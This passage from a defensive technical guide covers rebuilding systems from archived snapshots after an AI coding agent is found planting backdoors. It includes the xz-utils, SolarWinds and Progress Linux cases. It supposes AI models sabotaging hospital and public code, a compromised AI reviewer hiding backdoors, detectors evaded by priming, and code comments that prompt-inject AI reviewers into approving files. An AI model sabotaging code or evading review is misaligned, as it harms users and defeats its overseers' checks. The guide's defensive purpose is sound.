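Using only human reviewers would avoid the risk of a compromised AI reviewer, but people may miss more. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compared people and models on a related task, finding sabotage in records of AI research. With half marks for partial answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1%, GPT-6 Astra 32.6%, and people with AI help 21.9%. The differences may be partly due to chance, but all three scores are too low to justify relying on a single reviewer.

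An operator can use a suspect model to flag possible backdoors, because people can check each one. A clean result from that model is much weaker evidence that the code is safe. If there is an even chance that the model is helping the attacker hide backdoors, a detection rate of 83% falls to about 42%, and a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 10% to about 6%.

An older model is easier to trust if someone saved its weights and recorded their hash before the suspected system existed, because that system cannot have altered the saved copy. Older models are usually weaker reviewers, though, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a model may overlook the flaws its own family tends to write. Several models from unrelated developers are a better choice, although they were probably all trained on much of the same public code.

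Text in the code can also manipulate an AI reviewer. An attacker might write a comment telling the model to approve the file, and *The End of Code Review* says that nobody has a complete defence against this. Kekäläinen's article on xz-utils contains a harmless example near the end, a line apparently aimed at language models that tells readers always to praise him. Deleting comments before the review removes some of these instructions, but attackers can also put them in variable names or in the text a program displays.

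People should still read the small core that everything else relies on, such as the login program, the software installer and the first steps of the bootstrap. Several people should read each part independently. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes public collections of software that more than one reviewer has certified. It notes that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz-utils, so a careful review of one small library can protect many programs. The core has to stay small because reviewers who must certify thousands of packages will start to skim.

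### Clearing the changes between two snapshots

An operator who already accepts an old snapshot only needs to review what changed between it and a newer one. Kokkonis and colleagues similarly recommend using ROSA to check the existing code once and Lily to check each later version.

The operator first sets aside every file that is identical in both snapshots, and every generated file that somebody can recreate. Lily then compares the two versions of each program. In its test, PHP releases differed by 2.1 million lines on average, and Lily's reports narrowed the search to about 11 lines. Lily only narrows the search when it raises an alarm. If it raises none, AI reviewers can go through the original changes one by one, and people can read those that affect the core.

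The earlier cutoff calculation can show how much this is worth. If the review catches a share *d* of the backdoors added since the old snapshot, and the operator removes them, the rate at which backdoors enter effectively falls from *r* to *r*(1 − *d*). The best age is then where

*S*(*a*) = *v* / [*rc*(1 − *d*)].

The table uses the same invented numbers and exponential curve as before. The operator has accepted a six-year-old snapshot and reviewed everything added since.

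| Share of backdoors the review catches | Isolated machine, best age | Expected loss | Networked machine, best age | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 years | 8.0 | 1.4 years | 33.9 |
| 27% | 5.4 years | 7.9 | 0.8 years | 28.1 |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 7.6 | 0 | 21.0 |
| 83% | 2.4 years | 6.1 | 0 | 8.5 |

Review helps the networked machine far more than the isolated one, which gains little because an old copy already suits it well. Once review catches half of the backdoors, the newest copy becomes the best choice for the networked machine, and its operator no longer has to accept old flaws to avoid backdoors. The table leaves out the cost of the review and assumes that backdoors still hidden are as easy to catch as those in the tests, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

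Reviewers also need to see the old code, because an attacker may have put the first part of a backdoor in the old snapshot and the rest in a later change. When Wang and colleagues stopped AI reviewers from looking at earlier changes, detection fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. Lily has a related weakness. An attacker can first add harmless code that responds to the secret input, so that Lily learns to treat that input as normal, and add the harmful part later. In a simulation of this attack, Lily's detection rate for releases fell to 46%. A stricter setting restored the detection rate but raised the false alarm rate on clean releases to 18%.

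## Building a working system from several snapshots

Once the operator has checked an old snapshot and the changes since then, building usable machines from them usually takes several cutoff dates. In the earlier calculation, separate dates for a web server and for the programs that never use the network worked better than a single date. A rebuild also needs a seed system, a small, old, isolated system that the team uses to check and compile everything else. The seed system can be much older than anything that connects to the internet.

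### What to save before an incident

A recovery archive has to work without the internet. After GitHub disabled the xz-utils repository in March 2024, some people compiling Python needed xz 5.2.5, the version from before Jia Tan's arrival. One participant in the Python programmers' discussion *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor* found a second download site offline too. They eventually found a copy through an old address on the project's own site, but could not tell whether it was safe.

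| What to save | Why the team will need it |
|---|---|
| Source code, with all dependencies and the project history | To review and recompile programs |
| Compiled programs and their signed indexes | To start work at once, and to compare with rebuilds |
| Compilers, build tools and build records | To repeat old builds exactly |
| Firmware and drivers | To replace altered firmware when the maker's site is down |
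| Installers and licence keys for closed-source programs | Nobody but the supplier can recompile these programs |
| Manuals, hash lists and recovery instructions, all on paper | Every computer may be off or suspect |
| At least two old computers, with spare disks and disc drives | Old software may not start on new machines |

Nobody should update the firmware of the stored computers, since their age is part of the reason to trust them.

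### How often to capture and how long to keep the copies

A workable schedule is to make a copy on the first of every month and keep it for two years, or fifteen years if it is a January copy. The team also keeps one sealed pre-AI snapshot permanently.

Based on Debian's *mirror_size*, in June 2025 the source code and compiled packages for ordinary PC processors took up about 240 gigabytes of storage for Debian 13 and about 155 gigabytes for Debian 10, which was current in early 2021.

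| Copies | Number held | Storage | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, for two years | 24 | 5.8 TB | Networked machines |
| Yearly, from the third to the fifteenth year | 13 | 3.1 TB | Isolated machines, and old compilers |
| Sealed pre-AI snapshot | 1 | 0.2 TB | Seed system |
| Total | 38 | About 9 TB | |

All this fits on a single 20-terabyte disk, which cost about $500 according to *Apt archive mirrors in Git-LFS*. It would still fit even if the organisation's own programs, closed-source installers and larger future releases doubled the total. Saving Debian for every type of processor would be much more expensive, because Debian's *Mirror Size* puts the whole collection at 5.6 terabytes, and 38 copies would take about 212 terabytes.

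Storing unchanged files only once saves a lot of space. Cascadian fitted repeated snapshots from July to October 2023 into 974 gigabytes, about as much as three separate copies. But one damaged file then affects every snapshot that includes it. The yearly copies and the sealed copy should therefore be complete and kept on separate disks, with a second set in another building.

The intervals fit the earlier results, since the networked machine needs a fairly recent copy and the isolated machine's exact date is not critical. Keeping copies for fifteen years is long enough for most backdoors that are slow to be discovered. On the long-tailed curve, only 1.4% of newly discovered backdoors would be older than every regular copy, compared with 5% if copies were kept for seven years.

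Automatic deletion could undo the schedule. Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, builds its releases from dated copies of Debian packages. Tails' *Time-based snapshots of upstream APT repositories* gives the commands for extending the copies' expiry dates by hand and for removing copies the project no longer needs. This approach suits a project that rebuilds only its current releases, but a recovery archive should delete nothing until a person has approved the deletion.

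A team that starts today without old copies of its own can get them from snapshot.debian.org and old factory-pressed discs, but it then needs outside evidence of the dates of those copies.

### How long new releases wait

The team should save new releases immediately but wait before trusting them. For ordinary updates, waiting a few days avoids most malicious releases of popular packages, but urgent security fixes should not wait. In September 2025, an attacker stole one programmer's login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages, together downloaded more than two billion times a week. The malicious versions were online for roughly two hours. GitHub chose a three-day wait for Dependabot because that outlasts most such attacks without delaying updates for long.

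The team needs to wait much longer before accepting an archived copy for a rebuild. Waits of one year for networked machines and five years for the seed system would fit the earlier calculation, though its inputs were invented. One year would have been long enough for SUNBURST to be discovered, but not for the Magento backdoor.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that a project that waits relies on others to examine the release. It suggests that the package server instead hold back every new release for a while before distributing it. Archive operators can do some of the examining themselves through repeat downloads and rebuilds.

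### A cutoff for each component

Suppose a hospital discovers on 1 December 2026 that its AI coding agent has been hiding backdoors in software. The earliest trace of a backdoor dates from August 2026, but the logs go back only to May, and the hospital has had the agent since 3 March 2025. The agent's developer admits that copies of the same model have also sabotaged public projects, and that its own staff first used the model in October 2024.

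The earliest plausible date of access is then March 2025 for the hospital's own scripts and October 2024 for all outside software. Its monthly copies go back only to 1 January 2025, so for outside software the hospital has to use the yearly copy from January 2024, which is nine months older than necessary.

| Component | What the hospital uses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seed system | Sealed snapshot from spring 2021 | It never connects, so its old flaws matter less |
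| Kernel and basic libraries | Source from 1 January 2024, with backports | This source predates the model |
| Web server, browser and remote login | Newest source, after a review | Old versions have too many published flaws |
| Closed-source programs | Installers from 1 January 2024, on isolated machines | The hospital cannot inspect or recompile newer ones |
| The hospital's own scripts and settings | Copy of 1 March 2025 | The agent arrived two days later |
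| Passwords and keys | New ones | The agent may have copied the old ones |
| Patient records | The newest, after checks | Losing recent records could harm patients |

If the hospital used one cutoff date for all its software, it would have to choose between a web server from January 2024 and a kernel that the model may have altered.

### The order of recovery

The *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that an intruder who notices a recovery started too early may change tactics and defeat it. Investigators should first know roughly what the intruder wants, or at least have experts confirm that the aim isn't apparent. They should also be confident that they understand how the intruder keeps getting back in. NIST accepts that a deadline, such as a threat to destroy data, may force a team to act with less information. The team can prepare the seed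 system immediately, because that system never touches the compromised network.

Throughout the recovery, the team should talk in person or by telephone, because the intruder may be reading its email.

1. Investigators set the earliest plausible date of access for each supplier and each group of machines. Where the logs start too late, they use the first day on which access was possible. If they find an earlier trace at any point, the team comes back to this step.
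2. The team chooses a cutoff for each component and checks the copies against hashes that somebody published before the attack. If a copy fails, the team sets it aside with everything else on the same disk and looks for another set. If no other set passes, it uses the next older copy.
3. The team starts the seed system from a read-only disc on two old computers of different makes, after removing their network hardware. If the two computers give different results for the same job, all work stops until somebody knows why.
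4. On the seed system, the team compiles a newer compiler, then a newer one still, using the yearly copies for the versions in between. The team checks the results with an unrelated compiler and then compiles the chosen source. If an unexplained mismatch remains, the team uses an older version of that program or leaves it out.
5. The team applies the selected backports. If a fix needs a lot of other new code, it is better to review a newer version of the whole component.
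6. The team erases the working machines, replaces their firmware with known good copies, creates new keys on an offline computer and installs the newly compiled programs.
7. The team restores data to a separate test system, checks it, and connects the new machines one service at a time. If a machine makes a connection that nobody can explain, the team disconnects it and returns to step 2 for the programs involved.

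Files reach the seed system on write-once discs. The team should restart the seed system from its read-only disc after each batch, in case a file exploits an old flaw. The seed system never goes online, even after the recovery.

In step 7, the order of restoration depends on which services rely on others. NIST gives the example of restoring the server that checks people's logins before the file and message servers that rely on it. The team should list these dependencies in advance, including informal ones, such as an employee copying figures by hand from one system into another.

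### Progress Linux in 2024

Progress Linux, a small distribution based on Debian, rebuilt much of its infrastructure after the xz-utils attack. The attack did not affect its stable releases, but its source code server and main package server had both run the backdoored version. Progress Linux's *A backdoor in xz-utils (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) includes a dated log that begins on 29 March with the news of the backdoor.

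| Date in 2024 | What the team did |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Went back to xz-utils 5.4.5, locked down all systems, stopped processing packages, and checked the servers, source code and packages |
| 31 March | Set up a computer with no network on new hardware, moved everything from the first server to the second, and started erasing the first |
| 1 April | Created new keys on the offline computer, set up the first server again and started erasing a build machine |
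| 2 April | Set up a build machine for PC packages |
| 6 and 7 April | Set up temporary source code and package servers |
| 8 April | Finished rebuilding the stable collection |

The check on 30 March found no sign of an intrusion. But an affected server had held one of the project's signing keys, which was protected by a passphrase. An intruder who had copied the key and learned the passphrase could have signed malicious packages in the project's name. Progress Linux therefore decided to treat all its data and systems as compromised.

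The most urgent part took ten days. The log also lists 14 undated tasks that appear unfinished, including rebuilding packages for other processors and older releases. Any organisation planning a rebuild can expect a similar split, with a few services restored quickly and a long list of less urgent work remaining.

The plan had two weak points. The team kept its services available by moving everything from the suspect server to another one, but this also kept suspect software running. That was safe only if nothing from it reached the new machines. The log doesn't record which software the team installed on the new offline computer, so that software could have come from the weeks when the backdoor was in circulation.

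The official advice to victims of the SolarWinds attack is similar in places. *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, applies to federal agencies whose networks the attackers had explored beyond the initial breach. It tells them to disconnect from the internet for three to five days and follow its steps in a fixed order. They must replace passwords and other secrets, and check the firmware of network equipment against the manufacturer's hashes.

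CISA advises erasing machines that attackers altered, but allows an agency to keep a machine if the attackers only read its data. Progress Linux erased servers that showed no evidence of tampering. The stricter rule makes sense for a distribution because one altered build machine can put a backdoor into every user's computer. CISA also considered a full rebuild the safest option in many cases where attackers had gained administrators' credentials.

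CISA and Progress Linux differed more over which version to install. In December 2020, CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* ordered agencies to disconnect affected Orion products and wait for instructions to rebuild from trusted sources with the latest version. The next month, CISA (2021) allowed agencies without signs of further intrusion to use Orion again if they installed at least version 2020.2.1 HF2. The National Security Agency had examined that version and confirmed that the known malicious code was gone.

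Agencies that moved to the newer version avoided old flaws and relied on an outside inspection instead of the software's age. That made sense for a networked product with a well-studied backdoor. It would be riskier soon after a backdoor is discovered, because inspectors can only confirm the removal of code they already know about.

### What can go wrong

Old software may not start on a new computer. Most PCs have Secure Boot, which checks the signature on the first program that loads. On Linux, that program is usually shim, which Microsoft signs. Microsoft's 2011 certificate for signing shim expired on 27 June 2026. According to AlmaLinux (2026), programs signed before then still start on existing machines, but Microsoft now signs new programs with a certificate from 2023.

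The change causes problems for both new and old computers. fwupd's *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates* warns that some new computers accept only the 2023 certificate, so existing Linux installers may not start on them. Old servers and laptops that get no firmware updates cannot receive the new certificate, according to Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026*. They can still run old copies of shim, but not copies signed only with the new certificate. According to the Debian wiki, any shim update after June 2026 will have only the new signature.

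The problem should grow slowly, because Red Hat reports that hardware makers have no plans to remove the 2011 certificate soon. Red Hat has also released copies of shim with both signatures, which start on a machine that accepts either certificate. An archive should save some of these now. On the seed system, the team can switch Secure Boot off, provided it has checked the disc's hash.

Other certificates expire too. With old copies of Debian, the usual sign is the message "Release file expired". A stored computer with a flat clock battery can cause the reverse error, because its clock may reset to a date before a certificate became valid. The team should check the clock before it suspects an attack.

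A missing dependency makes a build stop or try to connect to the internet. The only reliable way to find missing dependencies in advance is to compile the important programs with the network cable unplugged. Teams should also do this whenever they add a program, because they can still download whatever is missing then.

Restoring infected data can let the intruder back into a clean system. NIST describes a team that recovers its directory of user accounts while the intruder still controls an account that manages it. Documents and databases can also contain small programs that run automatically. Warning signs include new accounts, scheduled tasks that nobody on the team created, and outgoing connections soon after the import. The team should restore the data to the test system first and export records as plain text where it can. It should import user accounts only after somebody has confirmed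 each one.

### When a later discovery condemns a snapshot

Someone may discover a backdoor in the chosen snapshot after the team has finished rebuilding. The team should therefore record which snapshot each program came from and which compiler produced it, so that it can find the affected machines within minutes. It also needs a rule for withdrawing trust, which could read as follows:

- Any member of the team can suspend a program or a whole snapshot immediately.
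- The grounds are a discovered backdoor, an unexplained hash mismatch, a stolen signing key, or new evidence that the attacker arrived before the cutoff.
- The suspension covers every snapshot that contains the program, and everything compiled while it was installed on the build machine.
- Reinstatement requires two people, neither of whom ordered the suspension, and a written explanation.

The team also has to decide how much else to suspend. Clever Cloud's *Backdoor in xz/liblzma (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) describes how the hosting company blocked the backdoored version straight away during the xz-utils crisis and returned a few services to 5.4.6. Anthony Liguori (2024) went further on a security mailing list that day, saying he would not trust anything from the project's website, including older releases, because someone with the signing key could have altered them.

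Suspending everything Jia Tan had signed would have excluded xz 5.4.6 as well as the known backdoor. That is the better starting rule because the team can reinstate a harmless release later. Old hashes from independent sources, such as Gentoo, can help the team clear older files.

The blocklist should use hashes as well as version numbers. Progress Linux's clean replacement for xz-utils was called 5.6.1+really5.4.5, so that computers would treat it as an upgrade from 5.6.1. A rule that blocked every version starting with 5.6.1 would also have blocked this clean version.

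Someone also has to be responsible for finishing the withdrawal. More than a year after the attack, the Debian FTP Team still had six of its 12 clean-up tasks marked as open, including withdrawing ready-made system images from cloud services. Some of that work may have been complete, but an operator could not tell from the list. The team should keep one clearly labelled offline copy of anything it withdraws, because investigators may need it.

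### Rehearsing the rebuild

NIST recommends both talking through scenarios in exercises and running tests on real systems. Tests can disrupt normal work, but a team has more time and help to fix a problem during a test than during an attack. Somani and colleagues also recommend that AI developers hold regular exercises for AI emergencies.

A useful yearly test would take about two days. The team members pick one of the yearly copies at random and start the seed system without a network. They then compile a current web server, apply one backport, and restore the previous night's data to the test system. People who did not write the instructions should carry them out, using only the archive. If they have to download anything or call a former employee, the organiser adds what was missing to the archive and repeats that step.

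Halfway through the exercise, the organiser announces that the chosen snapshot contains a backdoor. The team then has to suspend use of that snapshot, identify everything compiled from it and continue from an older copy. NIST also suggests having at least one member of each team play the attacker. That person could put an altered file in the archive beforehand to test whether the hash checks detect it.

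The test should include the automatic settings. Tanaka and colleagues found one project that tried to set a four-day wait for new releases but typed "default" instead of "default-days", so Dependabot ignored the setting and did not delay any updates.
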